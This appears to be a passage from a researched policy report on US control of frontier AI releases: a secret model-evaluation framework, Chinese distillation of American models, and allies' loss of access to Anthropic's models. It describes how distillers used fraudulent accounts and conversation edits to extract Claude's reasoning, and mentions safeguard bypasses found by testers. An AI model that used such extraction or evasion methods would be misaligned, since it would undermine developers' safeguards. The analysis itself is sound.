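OpenAI had an obvious reason to comply, since Commerce had taken Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier. But Commerce can legally require a licence only for exports, so a developer that could reliably identify its American users could refuse the government's request and still sell to them. Anthropic, however, found that it could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice, and any developer would be reluctant to lose all its foreign customers. Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing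 system* that the GPT-5.6 launch showed the government was making policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

### The secret framework

OpenAI went through this process before the framework existed. Officials finished the framework around August 1 and kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act on September 1, and its *Complaint* (2026) names BIS among the defendants.

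The government released 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) added "Very partly" under the headline *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of a further 30 records, despite reaching an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

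The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny reports that the list describes the framework as a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the legal authority behind the framework. The only such record the government identified was a draft executive order from May 24, more than a week before Trump signed the final version. Officials may have good legal arguments that they never put in a separate memo, but a draft order is weak support for a process that can delay a company's main product.

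There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret. If the NSA published its tests, foreign hackers would learn which abilities worry it most, and developers could train their models to do badly on the tests. The reason for also keeping the rules for taking part secret is less clear. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

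How much a developer knows about the framework may currently depend on the developer's size. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, the largest companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Open-source developers arguably need the information most, because they cannot withdraw a model if officials object after the launch.

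### GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. There seems to be no public account of whether any of these went through the framework, who tested them or whether officials asked for changes.

According to the list of withheld records, the government was still telling laboratories which partners it had cleared on September 17. That was ten weeks after OpenAI got its go-ahead, so the government was evidently clearing access to something other than GPT-5.6. Some of those messages may have concerned Mythos 5, because Anthropic had agreed to keep coordinating with officials on who could use it.

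The NSA may have decided that the newer models were not covered, though that would be surprising if it had considered the older ones dangerous. It seems more likely that the developers quietly completed the review before their announced launch dates. Anthropic had already promised officials early access to models that made a real advance. If the developers did complete the review quietly, the process has become less disruptive since June but much harder for outsiders to see.

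### Who counts as a trusted partner?

Under the order, early access is supposed to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". That suggests access for banks, hospitals and power companies, which could use a new model to find and repair flaws in their own systems before hackers can use the model. In a related passage, Trump told officials to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get such tools.

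In practice, developers send confidential lists of customers to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which is part of the White House, and the government tells them which customers it has cleared. A company therefore seems to need a developer to nominate it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says a place on the list may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access is also a commercial advantage, because if a bank gets a better model a month before its competitors do, it can use the model for much more than security.

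The benchmark has nothing to do with nationality, because a model's hacking ability is the same whoever uses it. Rivalry with China and Russia enters when officials decide which users to trust. The order doesn't mention an applicant's owners, staff or customers, so the only evidence is what officials have done:

- GPT-5.6 appeared to go first to a small set of American companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).
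- Commerce's June 26 list for Mythos 5 also consisted of American organisations, but it let their foreign employees use the model.
- Before the June order, officials had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to a foreign telecoms company that they linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

This suggests that a company's home country and owners matter more than its employees' citizenship. If so, an American power company could get early access for its Indian engineers, while a Dutch power company would have to wait. An American software firm with a large Chinese shareholder, or one that sells to customers in Russia, would be a harder case, and nobody outside the government can say how officials would treat either. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

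Giving a dangerous model to trustworthy users first makes sense, and ownership is a reasonable thing to check. But while the criteria are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials rejected a foreign company because it might pass the model to Beijing or because they wanted to give an American competitor a head start.

### Licensing without a law?

Conner is also vice president for technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and wrote its analysis of the framework. In it, he argues that the separate steps add up to "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" without clear authority from Congress. He worries mainly that a president could abuse the system by secretly giving one political party early access before an election, or by holding up a company's model while approving a competitor's.

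Critics on the right and in the centre say similar things. The Foundation for American Innovation called the process a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer, quoted in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), worried about "politically unfavored" companies, especially Anthropic. There are also doubts about whether Commerce's own testers are independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

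Many of these critics accept some government control. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created a useful framework but should have made the review mandatory. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as Anthropic had argued, but calls the June action "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Conner concedes that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

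In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House presents the order as a way to protect critical infrastructure while keeping America's lead. The best argument for acting quickly and with few fixed rules is that officials may learn what a model can do only weeks before its release, and a regulation that takes a year to write could be out of date by the time it is finished. OpenAI's 12-day delay was worthwhile if partners used the time to repair serious flaws, though nobody has published evidence of what they repaired.

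"Licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, but an ordinary licensing system also protects the applicant. A company that applies to BIS for an export licence gets a deadline, reasons for an intended refusal and a limited appeal. OpenAI had no published right to any of these. The evidence for a permanent system is also weaker than some headlines suggest. It consists mainly of the actions against two developers in June and a list of emails that the public can't read.

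OpenAI has asked for a more formal arrangement. In *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, it argues that decisions about the risks of frontier AI belong to "representative government", with transparency and the rule of law. This position is partly self-interested, since OpenAI would find it easier to comply with clear rules than a small competitor would, but the secret framework falls well short of those principles.

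### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give the government a legal power to stop a release. Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). In each, the ground for blocking a model is that it is dangerous, and none of the three was law as of December 4:

| Proposal | Power over releases | Status |
|---|---|---|
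| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Proposed and since revised |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government could block a dangerous model and require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

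The MONITOR Act comes closest to what critics say already exists. Under the other two, a developer could apparently release a model unless the government stepped in. Without binding standards, the FRONTIER Act might also give a regulator a lot of freedom to decide what "dangerous" means.

All three would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which the executive order only requires other agencies to consult. Commerce would then have direct power over releases and would no longer need to stretch export law to stop one. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, developers would still be negotiating with the White House in mid-2028.

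## How do Chinese developers train on American models, and what has Washington done?

Chinese developers distil American models by collecting the models' answers and training their own models on them. American companies and officials say several have done so on a huge scale, through accounts that hide their users' identities. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. But as of early December there was no public report that Washington had penalised any company for distillation, and American developers had created most of the practical obstacles to it.

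### How a weaker model learns from a stronger one

Suppose a company has a small model that is bad at algebra. The company sends 10,000 algebra problems to a much stronger model and saves the worked solutions. It checks the answers by computer, throws out the solutions with wrong answers, and trains its own model to predict the remaining solutions word by word. Every wrong prediction changes the model's weights slightly. After training, the small model can solve many algebra problems that were not among the 10,000.

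In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they had used answers from OpenAI's o1 model to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to teams short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can reuse it.

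The student learns the skills the answers demonstrate, such as how to plan a program or check a proof. It doesn't get the teacher's weights or architecture, and it learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover. The White House concedes in its memorandum on distillation that the resulting models do not match the full capabilities of the American ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The teacher's safeguards do not necessarily carry over either, so the student's developer has to build its own.

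Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* describes an Anthropic test of how much this reasoning helps. A model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The difference shows the benefit of full reasoning over summaries, not the benefit of distillation as a whole.

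Distillation is often uncontroversial. AI laboratories routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Even the US agencies that accused the six companies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique", according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

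A developer that distils a competitor's closed model may be breaking a contract. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. Whether the developer is also breaking the law depends largely on how it got the outputs. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that using false credentials might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Treating the outputs as stolen trade secrets would be harder, because it is unsettled whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets.

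### What the American companies disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and found ways around its access restrictions. Mahmood (2026) writes in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that OpenAI also reported distillation attempts from Russia. Uren (2026) notes in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Google described one campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini.

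Anthropic gave the most detail. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools |
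| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total. DeepSeek, by far the best known of the three companies, accounted for about 1 per cent. The average account made about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says the companies bought access from resellers, which mixed their requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore had to look for patterns across many accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same skill.

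Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses and data attached to the requests, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same behaviour. The evidence about MiniMax's purpose is especially strong. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which an ordinary business customer would have little reason to do.

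But Anthropic published only its conclusions, not the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. It also has a policy interest, because it has long supported chip controls and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for them. Its count of exchanges with Claude doesn't show how many of the answers went into a finished model.

### The September advisory

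The government made its own accusations on September 8, in a joint advisory by the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In the advisory, AA26-251A, the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI and say the campaigns have been running since at least late 2024, according to WaterISAC, a security information service for water companies.

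The agencies listed the models each company had targeted. They said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Z.AI had collected billions of tokens from Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, saying it left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. They may be right, but that doesn't tell us how much higher the figure should be.

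The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them.

Lyngaas wrote for CNN, in *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, that the advisory added evidence for the American accusations. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, said the advisory contained no evidence. Both views have some merit, because the advisory is specific enough about companies, dates and models for American developers to compare it with their own records, but outsiders have to trust the agencies about who was behind the accounts.

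### What Chinese documents show

Reuters avoided that problem by looking at what Chinese organisations say about themselves. In November it reported on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show that distillation has spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies are developing software to automate it, and specialist workers are preparing the training material.

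In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate material in languages other than Chinese. They scored this material and used it to train smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for groups of AI agents working on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to organise such work itself.

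In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies also encouraged distillation in a policy package for manufacturing. Government documents promote the technique as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but Reuters found that they do not tell companies to distil American models in particular.

These documents are good evidence that training on American output is normal in China, but weaker evidence for the secret campaigns, because developers who open fraudulent accounts don't publish papers about it. The projects with known numbers are also small. The Shanghai researchers used 5,000 answers, while Anthropic attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax.

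### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The three agencies wrote that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

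Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, argues for the official view. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Mahmood told Congress in April that copying would naturally keep this gap steady and that independent invention would probably make it more erratic.

The argument isn't very strong, because other things could also produce a steady gap. Chinese developers read American research papers, and they may have needed several extra months to get enough chips each time. Mahmood also concedes that it is "hard to estimate" how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

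The number of exchanges doesn't establish how much a developer depends on American models either. DeepSeek had fewer than one-eightieth as many exchanges with Claude as MiniMax, so the two companies may depend on Claude to very different degrees. But a few thousand well-chosen answers can be more useful than a million carelessly chosen ones, and DeepSeek is also accused of distilling models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Just Security points out that the effect of distillation also varies with the skill being copied and how well a laboratory uses the data.

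A distiller still needs chips, as well as a capable model to start from, so Anthropic argues that chip controls limit distillation too. The counterargument, which can also be true, is that distillation makes these controls less effective by letting China get more from each chip.

Cutting off Chinese developers' access to American models' answers would be a better test. American developers have recently begun to do this, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that their safeguards are part of the reason Z.AI's next large model is late (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026).

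### From the April memorandum to Chengdu

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, sent federal agency heads a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He also warned that companies relying on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in the models they produce, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*.

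Kratsios promised that the government would share information with American developers, help them coordinate, and work with them on better defences. On punishment, he committed only to "explore a range of measures". The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments, and it sent a formal message to Beijing.

Uren found the plan reasonable but feeble, and compared it to America's ineffective responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He thought tightening chip controls would have been the most useful step, but the memorandum did not mention them, perhaps because Trump was about to visit Beijing. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* is more hopeful, and describes the memorandum and a bill then in Congress as groundwork for real penalties.

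Developers also face a legal obstacle to coordinating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But because they are competitors, their lawyers worry that sharing more could break antitrust law. A Just Security article recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission state that narrow exchanges, such as lists of fraudulent accounts, are allowed, as they did for cybersecurity information in 2014.

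In July, Commerce officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. They warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft, according to people who spoke to Reuters. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against it where it constituted theft, but made no concrete commitments. The two governments disagree about what counts as theft, so the offer committed China to little.

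### What Congress would require of Commerce

In April, Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve evading access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's output. Officials could infer the purpose from, among other things, the volume and timing of the queries.

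As introduced, the bill would have the State Department lead an assessment of who is responsible, to be finished within 180 days. The Commerce Department would have several jobs:

- consult developers and outside experts on how attackers behave and how to stop them
- report the findings to Congress within 210 days, and update the report every year for three years
- keep checking for new attacks
- decide, through BIS and the committee that controls the Entity List, whether to add each company identified

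Commerce would have to consider each company but would not have to list any. A compulsory vote could still matter, because it is unclear whether anyone on the committee ever called a vote in the Megaspeed case. The bill would also create a public list of attackers and let the president freeze their assets.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In June, Huizenga proposed the text again as an amendment that gave Commerce decisions the original had given to State (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A related Senate bill from August, the *BLADE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), also relies on assessments by Commerce, through the under secretary who runs BIS. There is no public report that any of these proposals has become law.

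The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supports the House bill but considers its definition too broad because it relies heavily on companies' terms of service. A developer could widen the definition by rewriting its terms. The bill also counts any foreign attacker as an "entity of concern", regardless of country. A French start-up that trained a model on ChatGPT's answers in breach of OpenAI's terms could come before the same committee as DeepSeek, while an American start-up that did the same could not.

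### Why nobody is on the Entity List for distillation

After the September advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounts to intellectual property theft. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that BIS had listed nobody for such distillation by mid-October. BIS's next additions, in November, were Megaspeed and six other companies, which it listed over chip diversion. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military.

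BIS probably has enough evidence to act. It needs only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company's activities threaten national security or foreign policy. According to Just Security, the public record on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax already meets this standard.

But adding a company to the Entity List would not directly stop it from distilling. The list restricts exports, and sending prompts to a model probably isn't an export. Anthropic already refuses customers in China, and a company using false accounts would presumably keep using them. Listing would mainly affect chip sales, because BIS could apply a presumption of denial to a listed company's purchases, including H200 purchases that it now reviews case by case. The company's subsidiaries might still avoid these restrictions while BIS's rule on affiliates is suspended.

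Zhou reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has suggested that developers' own defences could make immediate government action less necessary.

### The October safeguards

On October 12, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning.

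One of them stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation once Claude has recorded its reasoning there, because distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning. It applies to new accounts on several models and to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic concedes in *Preserved thinking* that such edits also have legitimate uses, and some developers have had to change their software.

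Anthropic also built a filter that detects attempts to extract the reasoning. It tightens usage limits on accounts with repeated attempts, and since September 24 customers have had to pay for requests the filter blocks. Anthropic says the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. The company has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began extracting data.

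These measures cost Anthropic money because distillers are paying customers. The company says it has turned away trillions of tokens of their business and given up meaningful revenue. Developers that don't block distillers keep that income, and distillers can move to whichever model has the weakest protection, as Z.AI's staff did when they encountered Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic describes its evidence as early, and the company can count only the extraction it detects. The "10 to 100 times lower" figure, as quoted by Reuters, refers to reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show that distillers collect far fewer ordinary answers. In Anthropic's own test, a model trained on summaries of the reasoning still scored 71.8 per cent, so the safeguards make distillation less effective but do not end it.

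The September advisory recommends a more aggressive defence, in which developers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers suspected by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A customer whose request is blocked can at least see that and complain.

### China's reply

The day after the advisory, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry argues that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another, and that calling it an attack reveals American anxiety. The spokesperson accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and trying to suppress competition. The Foreign Ministry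 added that China's progress reflects its own strength in science and technology.

The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, saying in July that many American AI companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. American developers also trained their models on vast amounts of text from the internet, often without permission, and face lawsuits over it from writers, artists and news organisations. It is awkward for a company to call the use of its model's answers theft while defending its own use of other people's work as fair. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai see the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's AI progress, especially its open-source models.

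Much of this is persuasive as an argument against treating distillation itself as theft, but it is less persuasive as a defence of using false accounts. An American company can download a Chinese open-weight model and train on its answers without deceiving anyone, if the licence allows it. Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax got answers from its models through thousands of accounts opened under false pretences. A defender of the Chinese companies could reply that they had no honest way to buy access, because Anthropic refuses to sell to them. That explains the deception, but the neutrality of distillation as a technique still does not justify it.

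The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, but did not say what they would be. Beijing could do little to American AI developers directly, since they sell so little in China. Just Security expects that Beijing would be more likely to restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before. The United States has almost no capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths, so retaliation for sanctions over distillation could hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

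## What happens to allies and other countries?

Allies and other countries often lose access when Washington tries to keep a model or a chip from China and Russia. Some American measures cover every foreigner, and others restrict third countries through which the two rivals could get the technology. The June 12, 2026 order on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 is the clearest example of allies losing access. Britain asked for an exemption and reportedly did not get one. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but no ally is known to have obtained a promise that Washington won't cut off access again.

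### Who lost access in June 2026

Most of Mythos's foreign users had only just received it. On June 2, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* (2026). About 50 already had it. The new users included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions. HuffPost Korea's *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제* (2026) names four in South Korea: Samsung, the chipmaker SK hynix, the mobile operator SK Telecom and the Korea Internet & Security Agency. Anthropic also offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

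For some of these users, the immediate loss was small. Japan was still setting up a place to test the model, and its finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on June 16 that a pause was "not necessarily a major issue" (Financial Services Agency of Japan, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026). The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* says British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had integrated Fable 5 into their work. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, wrote that hospitals were "piloting" it, which is more plausible because the model had been public for only three days. Anthropic's older models also kept running.

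The order also covered foreigners at American laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, say that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and that the order locked out most of the laboratories' own engineers. That probably overstates the effect, since many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

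The June 26 list of permitted Mythos 5 users appears to have included no foreign organisations. Chatham House says every organisation on it was American, and Anthropic, in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, described them as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Commerce also cleared these organisations' foreign employees, so an Indian engineer at an American power company, for example, could use Mythos 5 again before the Japanese government could.

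Fable 5 became available again to everyone on July 1. SC Media UK reports that nationality checks were introduced first, but Anthropic didn't mention them when it announced the model's return to "users globally". The date when foreign organisations regained access to Mythos 5 is not public. On June 30, Anthropic said it was still working with the government on access for its international partners. The next day, HuffPost Korea reported that the South Korean partners were getting their access back.

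### The SK Telecom episode

SK Telecom, one of the South Korean partners and the country's largest mobile operator, lost access to Mythos before the order. Anthropic had added it to Project Glasswing in early June. Shortly afterwards the White House asked Anthropic to cut the company off because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* (2026) gives this account, based on reporting by WIRED.

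SK Telecom does very little business in China itself. In 2024 it had seven employees there and earned about $1.9 million. It once had larger interests there, including UNISK, a joint venture it formed in 2004 with China Unicom, a state-owned operator. In 2006 it put $1 billion into China Unicom bonds, which became a stake of about 6.6 per cent that it sold in 2009 for $1.3 billion. It still lists an investment of about $17 million in UNISK.

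American officials were apparently more worried about SK Group, the conglomerate the operator belongs to. Other companies in the group have extensive interests in China, including in semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, also part of the group, received Mythos at the same time, and there is no report that officials objected. If the group's Chinese business was the problem, a chipmaker would seem at least as worrying as a phone company. Officials may have known something about SK Telecom that they haven't disclosed, or they may have been more cautious about a company that carries other people's communications.

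SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that the claims "lack verified facts" and that it has no ties to China. Its $17 million investment in UNISK makes the denial of ties too strong, though that is a small sum for a national phone company. The Washington Post, citing two unnamed White House officials, had first reported only that a South Korean operator was involved, so all three of the country's main operators had to respond. KT and LG U+ said they had nothing unusual to report, according to *앤트로픽 AI 수출통제에 韓 통신사 의혹…통신3사 "연관 없다"* (서, 2026).

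It is unclear how much the episode contributed to the June 12 order. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* calls it a possible trigger, while Tom's Hardware says the order followed a separate dispute over the jailbreak that Amazon found. WIRED was told that officials did not threaten export controls when they asked Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, but Axios was told that officials did threaten controls over a foreign telecoms company. The Post reported that the administration had been considering controls for weeks. Most likely, the SK Telecom episode made officials doubt Anthropic's choice of partners, and the jailbreak then gave them a reason to act.

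Anthropic does not seem to have shared those doubts. On June 17, while both models were still offline, it opened an office in Seoul, signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry and named SK Telecom as one of its local partners. HuffPost Korea listed SK Telecom among the companies that regained access to Mythos in July, but nobody seems to have confirmed this. The White House had made a separate request about SK Telecom, so ending the export controls would not have automatically restored its access.

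Other foreign companies can learn little from the case about how to stay eligible. No official has published a test for ties to China, so a company cannot know whether a small joint venture, a sister company's factory, or shares it sold 17 years ago matter.

### Britain, Canada and Australia

Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom share intelligence with the United States and New Zealand as members of the Five Eyes alliance. They would be among the obvious candidates for any exceptions Washington made.

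Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order. An anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. Neither government has published a formal request or refusal. Insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead of exempting one country, and this happened two weeks later.

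Testing the models before their release did not protect Britain's access to them. On June 16 a minister told the House of Lords that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had been "one of only a handful of organisations" to test both models before release. *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (House of Lords, 2026) records one peer as saying that the institute had found ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed the testing but did not address that claim. Another peer defended Washington, saying it had no "sinister or hidden agenda" and had cut off American companies too. When asked about getting the controls lifted, the minister said only that Britain was in touch with the US government.

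In September Britain also lost some of its early access. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on September 1 without first letting AISI test it, though similar American organisations did get access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model. British officials worried about a wider "protectionist shift" among American developers.

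On September 24 the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti relayed a Politico report that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain their newest models (RIA Novosti, *СМИ: США запретили ИИ-разработчикам делиться новыми моделями с Британией*, 2026). Moscow has an interest in publicising quarrels between Western allies, but the original report was Politico's. If the report is right, Anthropic may not have had a free choice about Mythos 5.1. But OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release, around the time Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so the instruction may have come later or allowed exceptions.

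Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney talked more about reducing dependence than about getting an exemption. At the G7 summit in June, he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of "model risk" when important systems rely on one supplier. He did not blame Washington. "We will have done something wrong if we just accept this," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Cohere, a Canadian competitor of Anthropic, said it was getting a lot of interest from abroad.

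The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, made the order the lead item in its weekly digest, *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). There is no public report of the Australian government asking for an exemption.

### The European Union and Japan

The EU had asked for Mythos and had it for only a few days, and some of its politicians were furious. Christophe Grudler, a French member of the European Parliament, said the United States had shown it holds "a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports that Alexandra Geese, a German member, said the order showed that Washington sees Europe as an enemy. Government reactions were more mixed, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

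France went furthest. On June 16, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the country would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French developer Mistral. He also said that the domestic intelligence agency had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American data company Palantir. Lecornu cited the events of the previous days as proof that France could not depend on its partners' goodwill. An intelligence agency is unlikely to choose a new data system in four days, so the order probably affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision to replace Palantir.

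Japan dealt directly with the US Treasury and was less confrontational. Its three largest banks met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on May 12, and the American side said it would "positively consider" giving them access to Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Three weeks later, the Japanese government and several financial institutions had access.

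After the order, Katayama complained mainly about the lack of information from Washington, which four days later had still not given Japan a precise official explanation. She feared that three days of public access to Fable might have increased the risk of attacks. She accepted that the United States might control what it disclosed, as long as it treated Japan on a "most-favored basis", meaning at least as well as any other country. She also wanted to speed up tests with a second developer, which she did not name.

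During the suspension, the same three banks became eligible to use an advanced Google model, according to *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google's Advanced AI Tool*. A second American supplier is good protection against an order aimed at one developer, and is much easier to arrange than a national model. But it would not help if Washington restricted all American developers.

### South Korea, India and the Gulf states

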